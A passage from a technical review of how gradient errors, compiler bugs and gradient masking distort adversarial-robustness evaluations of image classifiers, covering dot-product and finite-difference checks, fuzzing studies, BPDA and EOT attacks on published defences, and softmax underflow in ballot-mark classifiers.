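Autodiff also has a forward mode, which carries a small change in the input through the program and returns the resulting change in the output. The dot-product test compares this mode with reverse mode. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a chosen input change $\dot{x}$, forward mode computes $J\dot{x}$. For a chosen set of output weights $\bar{y}$, reverse mode computes $J^\top \bar{y}$. The two results must satisfy

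$$\bar{y} \cdot (J\dot{x}) = (J^\top \bar{y}) \cdot \dot{x}.$$

For example, at the point $(2, 3)$, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 x_2, x_1^2)$ has derivatives 3 and 2 for its first output and 4 and 0 for its second. With $\dot{x} = (1, 1)$, forward mode returns $(5, 4)$, and with $\bar{y} = (1, 2)$, reverse mode returns $(11, 2)$. The dot product of $\bar{y}$ with the forward-mode result is $5 + 8 = 13$, and the dot product of $\dot{x}$ with the reverse-mode result is $11 + 2 = 13$.

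The test needs no step size, so it can be far stricter than a comparison with finite differences. In CuAD's four test programs, the two sides agreed to about $10^{-16}$, while the best agreement with finite differences was about $10^{-11}$. If the test fails, the evaluator can split the program in two and run forward mode on the first part and reverse mode on the second to find where the modes diverge.

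However, the dot-product test can pass when forward and reverse modes are wrong in the same way. *Recursive Improvement of a Differentiable Scientific Software Ecosystem* (2026) therefore treats the test as a check of internal consistency, and uses finite differences, exact formulas or an independent program to check that the derivative is the intended one. This matters for JAX because it derives its backward pass by transposing the forward-mode rules. If a programmer writes a wrong forward rule, JAX transposes the mistake and the test passes.

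PyTorch's gradient-testing function, gradcheck, avoids this by using finite differences instead of forward mode. It can compare the two sides of the identity for random $\dot{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, or compare every entry of the Jacobian separately. The random comparison takes much less computation. For an attack's loss, which is a single number, checking one direction takes two extra runs of the network, while checking every pixel value of a 32-by-32 colour image takes 6,144.

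| Fault | Finite differences or gradcheck | Forward mode against reverse mode |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong rule in reverse mode only | Detect it | Detects it |
| The same wrong rule in both modes | Detect it | Misses it |
| A cleaning step that `detach()` cut out of the graph | Detect it | Misses it, because both modes omit the step |
| A tiny derivative returned as 0 | Miss it if it is below the tolerance | Misses it if both modes return 0 |
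| A fault at inputs or in branches that the test didn't run | Miss it | Misses it |

Testing along a random direction can also make an error look small. If all 3,072 derivatives have similar sizes and autodiff sets one of them to 0, the result typically changes by about 2%. A test with a 5% tolerance would miss this, but one with a 0.1% tolerance would usually catch it. As Hückelheim and colleagues point out, an error that is nearly perpendicular to the chosen direction can pass even a strict test, so it helps to try several directions. The evaluator should also run the test on images that the attack visits, including unaltered images with their exact zeros, because a random input is unlikely to trigger the special cases in the last section.

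Both tests judge only whether the gradient is correct for the program, so the staircase from the first section can pass either one.

### Testing whole libraries

Yang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries*, automated these comparisons. Fuzzing means running software on many generated inputs to see where it fails. Their tool, ∇Fuzz, tested 3,906 functions in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and OneFlow, a smaller deep-learning library. It collected inputs from sources such as the libraries' own tests and altered them to make 1,000 new ones for each function. For each input, it worked as follows:

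1. It ran the function ten times and set it aside if the outputs varied.
2. It compared the ordinary output with the outputs under reverse and forward mode, which should all be the same.
3. It compared the gradients from reverse mode, forward mode and finite differences. (OneFlow had no forward mode.)
4. If everything agreed, it repeated the procedure on the gradient function to test second derivatives.

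Many mismatches were false alarms. For example, the absolute value function has no slope at $x = 0$, but JAX gives 1 there and a central difference gives 0. To filter out such cases, ∇Fuzz sampled five random points within $10^{-4}$ of the input. If the output or the finite-difference slope at any of them differed from that at the input, it treated the function as non-differentiable there and dropped the case. It also dropped functions whose input and output had different precisions, and used finite differences only for high-precision inputs. The two filters reduced the share of false alarms among gradient mismatches from 66.7% to 22.4%. The researchers checked manually and found that the filters had removed no real bugs, although sampling within $10^{-3}$ would have removed two in PyTorch.

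∇Fuzz found 173 bugs. Developers confirmed 144 of them, including 117 that nobody had reported before, and rejected six. Of the confirmed bugs, 107 were in automatic differentiation (46 in reverse mode only, 14 in forward mode only and 47 in both). Another 33 were in the functions themselves, and four were in the libraries' own tools for checking gradients by finite differences. A bug in such a tool can make a correct gradient fail the check, and presumably can also make a wrong one pass.

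How many of these bugs would affect an attack on an ordinary image classifier? Yang and colleagues describe five cases of wrong values in detail:

| Function | Fault | Effect on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's `trace`, which adds up a matrix's diagonal | For a 4-by-2 matrix, reverse mode gave a slope of 1 to three entries instead of two | None, since classifiers rarely use it |
| PyTorch's `hardshrink`, which sets small values to 0 | With the threshold at 0, the slope at input 0 was 0 instead of 1 | Only if a network uses this threshold and has exact zeros |
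| PyTorch's `rrelu`, a relu with random slopes for negative inputs | With slopes between −2.9 and −2.7 in training mode, positive inputs got a slope of 0 instead of 1 | Severe, but networks normally use small positive slopes |
| JAX's `pow`, which computes $a^b$ | A second derivative was wrong at $a = 2$, $b = 0$ | None, since PGD uses first derivatives |
| JAX's `dynamic_index_in_dim`, which picks an array entry | For an index outside the array, the output changed from 1 to 4 under reverse mode | None unless the network has an indexing error |

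None of the five cases would change an attack on a standard convolutional network. The `hardshrink` case is the same kind of error as the one with two cancelling relus in the second section. The filter did not remove it because the slope at every neighbouring point is 1.

∇Fuzz found 71 of the confirmed bugs by comparing first derivatives. Some of those were in forward mode, which PGD doesn't use, and others caused crashes, which an evaluator would notice. A standard classifier needs perhaps a dozen functions, such as convolution, relu and cross-entropy, out of the 1,071 that ∇Fuzz tested in PyTorch. Probably very few of the 71 bugs, and possibly none, could affect it. A defence with unusual operations is more likely to be affected, because fewer people have used those operations and noticed their faults. The tested software versions date from 2022.

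Deciding what counts as a bug is still difficult. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes a tool that takes a known bug in one function and looks for it in similar ones. PyTorch's `argmax` returns the position of the largest value, so by design it has no gradient, while `amax` returns the value itself and has one. The tool had to discard a false alarm that came from applying the rule for `argmax` to `amax`.

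There appears to be no published test of Enzyme on a comparable scale. CuAD provides a small outside check on one program, which adds up the velocities that thousands of vortices induce. Enzyme's gradient agreed with CuAD's to $4 \times 10^{-15}$, and CuAD's gradient also passed the dot-product test. This is strong evidence that Enzyme's gradient is correct for that program, but the program is a loop over smooth arithmetic, without the nested branches, integers and ambiguous types that cause trouble for Enzyme.

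### Bugs that depend on the compiler

Yang and colleagues tested library functions one at a time, but compiling a whole network can introduce other errors. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 116 confirmed bugs that made torch.compile produce wrong outputs without an error message. The largest group, 25 bugs, involved operations that overwrite a tensor in place, usually when another name referred to the same memory. Five existing testing tools together caught only 33.8% of the bugs in a benchmark. Li, Li and colleagues then built a tool based on the patterns they had found, and it detected 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed or fixed.

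Some compiler bugs appear only on a later call. A compiler saves the code it produces and reuses it if certain conditions still hold. If it fails to check one of them, the next call runs outdated code. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested sequences of calls in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and MindSpore, another deep-learning framework. The testing tool ran each sequence without compilation, with a fresh compilation for every call, and with saved code. It found 117 bugs, of which 35 depended on earlier calls, including 22 in PyTorch. Developers had confirmed 35 of the 39 bugs reported to them.

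In one earlier case that they reproduced, a PyTorch program ran a compiled model whose weights didn't require gradients, then turned gradients on and ran it again. The second output was correct, but the weights had no gradients. If the same thing happened to an input, PGD code would probably stop with an error when taking the sign of the missing gradient. Another case would be harder to notice in an attack: a compiled model kept using its old weights after the program had loaded new ones. An evaluator who tested several saved versions of a network in one session could attack the first version every time. Resetting the compiler between networks or running the attack in eager mode removes this risk.

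Ge and colleagues also compared gradients more strictly than a single tolerance allows, by reporting a mismatch whenever one value was exactly zero and the other was not, however small. This rule suits PGD attacks that step by the sign of the gradient, because a tiny nonzero value produces a full step and a zero produces none.

### How far compiled models differ from the originals

Even a compiler without bugs usually changes a network's outputs slightly. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, compiled three image classifiers with each of torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on a CPU and a GPU. They ran 100 random test images through each original and each compiled version. The outputs differed in all 18 combinations, and the largest difference in each was between about $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-6}$. The lowest figures look too small for 32-bit arithmetic,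 in which neighbouring numbers just below 1 are $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. The compiled versions predicted the same label as the originals for every image.

The differences come from rounding. In a small example, TVM turned $((0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1)/\sqrt{1.0}$ into $0.1x + 0.2$, which is the same function in exact arithmetic but rounds differently.

Agreement between the compiled and original networks on 100 random images is statistically compatible with different labels on up to about 3% of such images. Random images also don't represent adversarial examples, which may lie very close to the boundary between two labels if the attack stops as soon as the label changes. An example found on the compiled network may then fail on the original, so the evaluator should verify it on the version whose robustness the paper reports. Chen and colleagues found that an unmodified compiler can change a model's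 behaviour on particular inputs even though the two versions agree on ordinary ones.

These measurements cover only outputs, and a tiny difference in output can accompany a large difference in gradient. If a ReLU receives $3 \times 10^{-8}$ in the original network and $-3 \times 10^{-8}$ in the compiled one, its output changes by only $3 \times 10^{-8}$, but its slope changes from 1 to 0, so no gradient passes back through it. One such neuron among millions would rarely change an attack, but an evaluator still has to compare the gradients to know whether compilation changed them.

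### Why bug counts are not failure rates

The count of 107 autodiff bugs does not show how many robustness evaluations are wrong, because a bug in `trace` may affect no evaluation while a single bug in convolution could affect nearly all of them. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many evaluations ran the faulty operation on inputs that trigger the bug, and in how many of those the error was large enough to make the attack fail, but none of these studies counted evaluations.

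Bug counts also depend on how people searched. Fuzzers choose strange inputs, such as an index outside an array, so the 40 bugs that Ge and colleagues found in MindSpore and the 17 they found in JAX don't show how likely an attack is to fail in one compared with the other. Li and colleagues started from 2,542 reports on PyTorch's issue tracker and kept only those that developers had confirmed, explained and closed. Their sample leaves out any wrong result that nobody noticed, and an attack that fails because of a bad gradient is easy to overlook.

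For the same reason, a low count would not be reassuring. A better estimate would come from rerunning a random sample of published evaluations with their original software and checking the gradients at the attacked images.

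## Defences that looked robust until the attack was adapted

Researchers have rerun a number of published evaluations, mostly to try stronger attacks rather than to look for software bugs. These attacks were usually adaptive, meaning designed for the particular defence. In many cases autodiff had returned the correct gradient and the original attack had still failed. Some of the successful attacks deliberately used an incorrect gradient.

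### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They left out two defences with mathematical proofs of robustness and one that claimed to resist only attackers who cannot see inside the network. One of the nine was a detection method that its inventors had not intended as a defence. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning the design of the defence masks the gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

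The attacks could not push the other two defences below the accuracy their inventors had claimed. Both defences train the network on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031, or about 8/255.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three types of obfuscated gradient:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect because the defence contains a step function or is numerically unstable. The zero slope of a staircase belongs here, although it is the correct derivative.
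- *Stochastic gradients* change from run to run because the defence is random.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* become extremely small or large because the defence runs a long chain of computations.

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that shows how many levels the value has passed. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel almost never changes the row, so the encoding's gradient is almost always zero. The defence's inventors therefore tested it with an attack designed for discrete inputs and reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 80% with adversarial training.

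Athalye and colleagues attacked it with *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA), which works as follows:

1. Find a smooth function that stays close to the troublesome layer.
2. Run the network forwards with the original layer in place.
3. Run it backwards with the smooth function's derivative in place of that layer's derivative.
4. Take a PGD step and repeat, always testing the result on the original network.

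Many defences clean an image and return something close to the original, so the smooth function for them can be $g(x) = x$, whose slope is 1.

On the rounding staircase from the first section, where PGD never left $x = 0.3$, BPDA gives a slope of 1. PGD with a step of 0.01 then moves to 0.31 and then to 0.32, which is an adversarial example. On the tilted staircase, $q(x) - 0.1x$, where PGD had moved in the wrong direction, BPDA gives a slope of $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, so PGD now increases $x$.

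For thermometer encoding, the smooth function turns each step into a ramp. At level $k$ of $l$ it is

$$\min(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1).$$

(Athalye and colleagues state that rounding the ramp down recovers the encoding, but it has to be rounded up.) With BPDA, accuracy fell from 50% to 0%. The adversarially trained version's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because that version had been trained against the weaker attack. Masking can therefore make a network less robust as well as distort the measurement of its robustness.

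BPDA uses a gradient that is not the program's derivative because the derivative describes only an infinitesimal change. The attacker can move each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ and needs to know how the loss changes over that distance. On a staircase, the slope of the overall trend is a better guide to that change than the slope of a single stair. At 0.3, a small-step finite-difference check would measure 0 where BPDA returns 1, so the BPDA gradient would fail the check. The attack is still valid because the attacker uses the original network to test whether the label has changed.

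In PyTorch, an evaluator can keep the layer's output as $q(x)$ but set its slope to 1 in the backward pass by writing the layer as $x + (q(x) - x)$ and detaching the bracket from the graph. An accidental `detach()` can ruin an attack because it also stops gradients from flowing through the detached term.

BPDA usually works better when it keeps the original layer in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend, a defence that cleans images with a generative model. BPDA may also need more steps than an ordinary attack because its gradients are only approximate.

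### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Another of the nine defences resizes each image to a random size, then adds zero padding at random around it to make it 331 by 331 pixels. The original images are 299 pixels wide and the resized ones between 299 and 330, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its inventors attacked a small, fixed set of these combinations and measured 32.8% accuracy. They considered an attack on a much larger set computationally impossible.

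An attacker doesn't have to try every combination, because a random sample gives a good estimate of the average. This is the idea behind *expectation over transformation* (EOT). If $t$ is a random transformation and $f$ is the quantity that the attack wants to raise, the attacker follows the gradient of its average:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

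At each step, the attacker draws $n$ new transformations, computes the gradient for each and averages the gradients. This reduced the resizing defence's accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. The defence's inventors had tested it with an attack that used a fixed set of transformations and overfitted to that set.

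An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient benefits greatly from averaging gradients over random draws. Suppose the gradient at a pixel averages 0.1, and single draws vary around that value with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. One draw has the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws raises this to 84%, but requires 100 backward passes per step.

EOT alone doesn't work if every draw has a slope of zero. For example, a defence might add random noise to $x$ and then round the result. Its average output rises smoothly with $x$, but each draw is a step function, so the slopes that EOT averages are all zero. The first equality in the formula fails here because the step function has jumps. The attacker then needs BPDA for the rounding and EOT for the noise. Athalye and colleagues combined the two against defences that rebuild images from randomly chosen parts,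 and reduced the accuracy of the strongest one to 0%.

### Long computations and reparameterisation

Defense-GAN relies on a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a realistic image. To classify an image $x$, it searches for the $z$ that brings $G(z)$ closest to $x$ and then classifies $G(z)$. The search uses many steps of gradient descent, so an attacker who differentiates the whole defence has to go backwards through every step. Over 200 steps, a derivative that shrinks by a tenth each time falls to less than a billionth of its original size, and one that grows by a tenth each time becomes almost 200 million times larger. Scaling all the derivatives equally wouldn't affect PGD's sign step, but some may shrink while others grow, and rounding error can swamp the small ones. When Defense-GAN's inventors attacked it by differentiating through the whole defence,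 they fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on the size of the change to the image.

*Reparameterisation* avoids the loop. The attacker searches over $z$ instead of $x$ and minimises

$$\|G(z) - x\|^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where the first term keeps the generated image close to the original and the second falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. The gradient now passes through the generator only once. If Defense-GAN always found the closest image, it would leave $G(z)$ unchanged, and the classifier would get it wrong.

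Athalye and colleagues found such an image in every case, with changes about 1.4 times as large as an undefended network requires. But the images failed against the actual Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search moved them to other points. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of images, so the study counts the defence as partially broken. It is unclear whether the other images were safe or the approximation was too crude. Defences that clean images with a diffusion model also run a long loop, but some evaluations of them used software that computed the gradient incorrectly.

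### Thirteen defences that already had adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack by their own inventors, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got around all of them with existing techniques. The defences' inventors had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

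The five examples below, all on CIFAR-10, failed for different reasons.

| Defence | Why the original attack failed | What Tramèr and colleagues did | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | Jumps in the loss made the gradient valid only very close to each point | Estimated the slope over a wider area | 50.0% → 0.16% |
| Error Correcting Codes | A chain of sigmoids and logarithms was numerically unstable | Removed the chain, changed the loss and targeted each wrong label in turn | 57% → under 5% |
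| ME-Net | The attack didn't average over the randomness | Averaged 40 gradients per step | 35% → 15% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Ten small steps were too few | Used larger and more steps, several restarts and a second type of attack | 48% → 0% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | The loss could rise without bringing a wrong label closer | Targeted each wrong label in turn | 55% → 37% |

k-Winners Take All masks its gradients deliberately. It keeps only the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many neurons on or off. Tramèr and colleagues describe estimating the slope from the loss at many random points around the image. (Their printed formula averages gradients at those points instead, which would miss the jumps.) With 20,000 points per step and 100 steps, the attack makes about two million evaluations per image. The 50.0%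 in the table is for the adversarially trained version, so the defence had removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training.

The faulty operations in the Error Correcting Codes defence served almost no purpose. Tramèr and colleagues compare them to $\log(\exp(y))$, which equals $y$ in exact arithmetic but can ruin the gradient in floating point.

The last two defences show that BPDA and EOT aren't enough. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training can work as a set of detectors, one per label, with the highest score deciding the label. The original attack's loss was the highest score among the wrong labels, which it tried to raise. If the right label scores 5 and two wrong ones score 3 and 1, adding 2 to all three scores raises the loss from 3 to 5 but leaves the label the same. The attack could therefore fail even with a perfect gradient and a perfect search. This loss was not *consistent*,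 which Tramèr and colleagues define as higher values always meaning a stronger attack.

EOT can fail in the same way. One detector measured how much the network's scores changed under random noise. Its inventors attacked it using EOT with the ordinary loss, which produced images that the network classified with suspiciously high confidence, and the detector caught most of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the scores match those of an unaltered image from another class. Using EOT with this objective, the attack always fooled the network and evaded the detector.

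They conclude that evaluators cannot automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere" and its two evaluations

"Ensemble everything everywhere", the defence from the first section whose accuracy fell from 61.8% to 11.3%, stacks noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. It takes a prediction from each of several layers of the network and combines them with an operation called CrossMax. CrossMax shifts the scores so that no single layer or label dominates, then returns the third-highest score among the layers for each label.

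*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) evaluates this defence. A corrected version (Zhang and colleagues, February 2025) has a new title and three more authors. The two versions report the same figures up to a point and then differ.

| Attack | Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Both | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | Both | 54.0% | 34.6% |
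| Attack a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | Both | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Add EOT | Both | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Fine-tune the images on the full defence | First | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Restart the fine-tuning several times | First | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Use more steps, more averaging and another loss | Corrected | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combine with a second team's attack | Corrected | 10.9% | 13.6% |

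The first version's fine-tuning had the bug described in the first section, which let the changes exceed the limit, so that version's last two rows are unreliable. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug.

The correction changes the conclusion more for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. Random guessing would score 1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so the first version's 0.3% suggested that the defence had no robustness. With the corrected figure of 13.6%, it may have a little. On both datasets, the defence is still far less robust than AutoAttack had indicated.

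The third row is good evidence that CrossMax masked the gradient. If CrossMax had made the network robust, images built on the copy should have failed against the full defence. The masking may occur because, for each label, most of the gradient passes through whichever layer ranks third, and a small change to the image can alter the ranking. Unlike BPDA, this attack replaced the operation in the forward pass as well as the backward pass. This worked because the two versions behave similarly enough for the same images to fool both.

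The defence's inventors had also pointed out that attacks making large changes to an image produce recognisable features of the target class, such as cat-like features when the target is "cat". Earlier robust networks had this property, but ME-Net had it too, so recognisable changes are weak evidence of robustness.

### A smooth front end that misled AutoAttack

All the masking described so far came from steps, randomness, long loops or unstable arithmetic. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) produced strong masking without any of these. They froze the weights of an ordinary classifier and placed a small convolutional network in front of it to add a correction to each image. They trained this front end on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, with a very small learning rate.

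They also tested a random ensemble, which picks one of three such networks each time it runs. These are the results on 500 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-18, a standard classifier, and a limit of 8/255:

| Attack | One network | Random ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD with 50 steps and five restarts | 88% | 89% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks (for the ensemble, with EOT and Square) | 75% | 70% |
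| Square, a random search that uses only outputs | 1% | 74% |
| PGD with finite differences | 5% | 64% |
| BPDA | 0% | 3% |

Without the front end, PGD reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 0% and the ensemble's to 2%, so the front end caused the resistance to gradient-based attacks. Randomness protected the ensemble against Square, under which it kept 76% accuracy even without front ends. Square compares the loss before and after each change, but in a randomised ensemble the two values may come from different networks. Combining the front end with randomness defeated both gradient-based attacks and Square.

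The gap grew when Boytsov and colleagues used classifiers adversarially trained with a limit of 2/255. The ensemble then kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples built on the classifier alone reduced its accuracy to 18.2%. At the time, the best result on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, was 71.1%.

Numerical failure is an unlikely cause. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients during attacks and found no infinite or NaN values, and only 10–30% of the values had a magnitude below 0.01. They did not compare the gradients with finite differences, but the front end consists of common operations whose derivative rules are well tested. The gradients were therefore probably correct but uninformative. Accuracy also stayed above zero when the attacker could change every pixel by any amount, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign of masking.

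Boytsov and colleagues don't explain why this training makes the gradient uninformative. A function of one variable shows how a smooth front end could do it:

$$f(x) = x - 0.01\sin(200x).$$

The output is always within 0.01 of $x$, so a classifier behind it would behave almost as before. But the slope is $1 - 2\cos(200x)$, which is −1 at $x = 0$ and negative at a third of all points. An attacker who starts at 0 and follows the slope to raise $f$ would move left and get stuck at about −0.005, where $f$ is only 0.003. Moving right to 0.03 would have raised $f$ to 0.033. BPDA avoids this problem by treating the slope as 1, and a finite difference with a wide enough step would also point right.

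The adapted attack used a version of BPDA that took the gradient of the classifier alone, at the unprocessed image. This worked because the front end changes images so little that it barely affects the adversarial examples.

### Which defences researchers re-examine

These results are more surprising because the two large studies did not pick only defences that already looked weak. Athalye and colleagues covered every eligible defence from one conference. Tramèr and colleagues chose published defences that each illustrated a different idea, and reported every one they selected. They had expected one of these, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, to withstand their attacks.

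Neither study gives a reliable failure rate for defences in general. Even if the nine defences from 2018 were a random sample, seven failures would be compatible with a true rate between about 40% and 97%. The thirteen from 2020 are not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues chose only one defence from each group they expected to fail in the same way. Reports on a single defence are even weaker evidence of frequency, since researchers have less reason to publish an attack that fails. Boytsov and colleagues built their own example, which shows that AutoAttack's attacks can overstate accuracy by more than 70 percentage points, but not that this is common.

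The individual cases are much stronger evidence about causes. When researchers change one part of an attack and rerun it on the same network, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax, the fall in accuracy shows how much that part had weakened the attack. If they change several parts at once, a large fall shows only that the original evaluation was too weak.

The pattern was still continuing in May 2026. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle in which adaptive attacks keep breaking new defences. It overstates the 2018 result, however, by counting all seven defences as circumvented. The paper treats adversarial training as the main empirical exception, but with serious drawbacks: the method scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on unaltered images and doesn't protect against types of change absent from training.

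## Attacks that failed because the gradient was computed badly

Some attacks failed because the software returned the wrong derivative, when the correct one would have helped. This differs from most of the cases in the last section, where autodiff returned the correct derivative but it didn't help the attack. Researchers have documented wrong derivatives for ordinary classifiers of ballot marks, where the derivative was too small for the computer's number format, and for defences that clean images with a diffusion model, where code written to save memory differentiated the wrong computation.

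### Zero gradients in undefended networks

A machine that counts paper ballots has to decide whether each bubble is marked or blank. Mahmood and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on 40-by-50-pixel scans of single bubbles, without adding any defence. They trained one version of each classifier only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, and another on those plus about 424,000 artificial marks close to the boundary between the two.

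They then ran PGD on three of the classifiers for 20 steps of 0.00155 each, just enough to reach the limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). The attack started from 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles, all clear cases that the classifier had labelled correctly. They counted a step as having a zero gradient if the derivative for every pixel was exactly 0.

| Classifier | Training images | Marks with a zero gradient at the first step | Blanks with a zero gradient at the first step |
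|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM) | Clear cases | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Linear classifier (SVM) | With borderline marks | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| SimpleCNN (three convolutional layers) | Clear cases | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| SimpleCNN | With borderline marks | 498 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| ResNet-20 | Clear cases | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| ResNet-20 | With borderline marks | 23 of 500 | 156 of 500 |

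A random start may help PGD avoid a zero gradient at the first step, but Mahmood and colleagues warn that zero gradients were so common that the attack could still encounter one later.

The affected classifiers were extremely confident. In each group where all 500 images had a zero gradient, the average probability of the wrong label was 0.0. The SimpleCNN trained on clear cases gave blanks an average probability of about $10^{-21}$ of being marks, but none of those blanks had a zero gradient.

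### Softmax minus label

The connection between confidence and the gradient comes from the cross-entropy loss. A classifier's last layer gives each label $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If $c$ is the correct label, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$, and the term $-z_c$ adds −1 for the correct label only. The result is "softmax minus label":

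$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others.

Suppose there are two labels and the correct one leads by a gap of $\Delta$. The wrong label then has probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{\Delta})$, which is close to $e^{-\Delta}$ when the gap is large. The derivatives for the two logits are $-p$ and $p$, so the gradient for the image is

$$\nabla_x L = p \, \nabla_x (z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{correct}}).$$

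The probability only scales this gradient, so in exact arithmetic it would not affect PGD's sign step.

Mahmood and colleagues examined two borderline marks that look alike. ResNet-20 had a zero gradient for one but not the other.

| | Zero gradient | Nonzero gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 49.218 and −48.582 | 18.516 and −18.059 |
| Gap | 97.8 | 36.575 |
| Probability of the wrong label | $3.4 \times 10^{-43}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$ |

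According to their explanation, the second probability underflows to zero in the left-hand case, so the softmax returns exactly $(1, 0)$. Subtracting the label, which is also $(1, 0)$, leaves $(0, 0)$, and these zeros propagate back through every layer to the image.

### Flushing to zero

This explanation is incomplete, because 32-bit arithmetic can represent $3.4 \times 10^{-43}$. (The following check is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's printed logits.) Ordinary 32-bit numbers go down to about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, and *subnormal* numbers, which have fewer significant digits, go down to $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. The probability is about 240 times that minimum, so the computer can store it with an error of at most 0.2%, and its sign would be correct.

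The result is exactly zero only if something removes subnormal numbers. Many processors have a mode that does this, called *flush to zero*, because subnormal arithmetic can be slow, and fast-math settings often turn it on. The gap at which $e^{-\Delta}$ becomes zero therefore depends on the mode as well as the number format:

| Format | Zero above this gap if subnormals are kept | Zero above this gap if they are flushed |
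|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | 17.3 | 9.7 |
| 32-bit | 104.0 | 87.3 |
| 64-bit | 745 | 708 |

The gap of 97.8 lies between the two 32-bit thresholds. Flushing would explain the zero, but Mahmood and colleagues don't establish that it happened. They repeated the calculation in Octave, which uses 64-bit numbers by default, and $3.4 \times 10^{-43}$ is far above the underflow threshold in that format. An evaluator could find out by computing $e^{-97.8}$ in 32 bits on the same GPU. Other images may have had gaps above 104, which give zero with or without flushing.

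Mahmood and colleagues report that the derivative became zero at the softmax, before the backward pass reached a convolution. A derivative of $3.4 \times 10^{-43}$ could also be lost in a convolution, because PyTorch by default runs convolutions on recent NVIDIA GPUs in TF32 format. TF32 has the range of 32-bit numbers but keeps only 10 binary digits after the leading one. Even with subnormals, it can't represent anything much below $10^{-41}$, so the derivative would round to zero. Mahmood and colleagues also say that turning TF32 off would not remove the problem and would make training about ten times slower.

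Rounding can damage a gradient even when it doesn't underflow. In the right-hand example, the derivative for the correct label should be $-1.3 \times 10^{-16}$. The computer calculates it by subtracting 1 from a probability just below 1, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. The result is either 0 or hundreds of millions of times too large, so the attack in effect follows only one of the two logits. This does little harm here because the logits are almost mirror images, so raising one usually lowers the other. With ten labels, it could send the attack in a poor direction.

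A finite-difference check of the loss would not expose the underflow. At a gap of 97.8, the computed loss is $-\log 1 = 0$ for the image and everything close to it, so the estimated slope is also 0. Switching to 64 bits doesn't help, because $1 + 3.4 \times 10^{-43}$ still rounds to 1. The evaluator would have to apply the check to the difference between the logits.

### Losses that use the logits directly

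The usual remedy is to attack the logits without turning them into probabilities. The *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein introduced, is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

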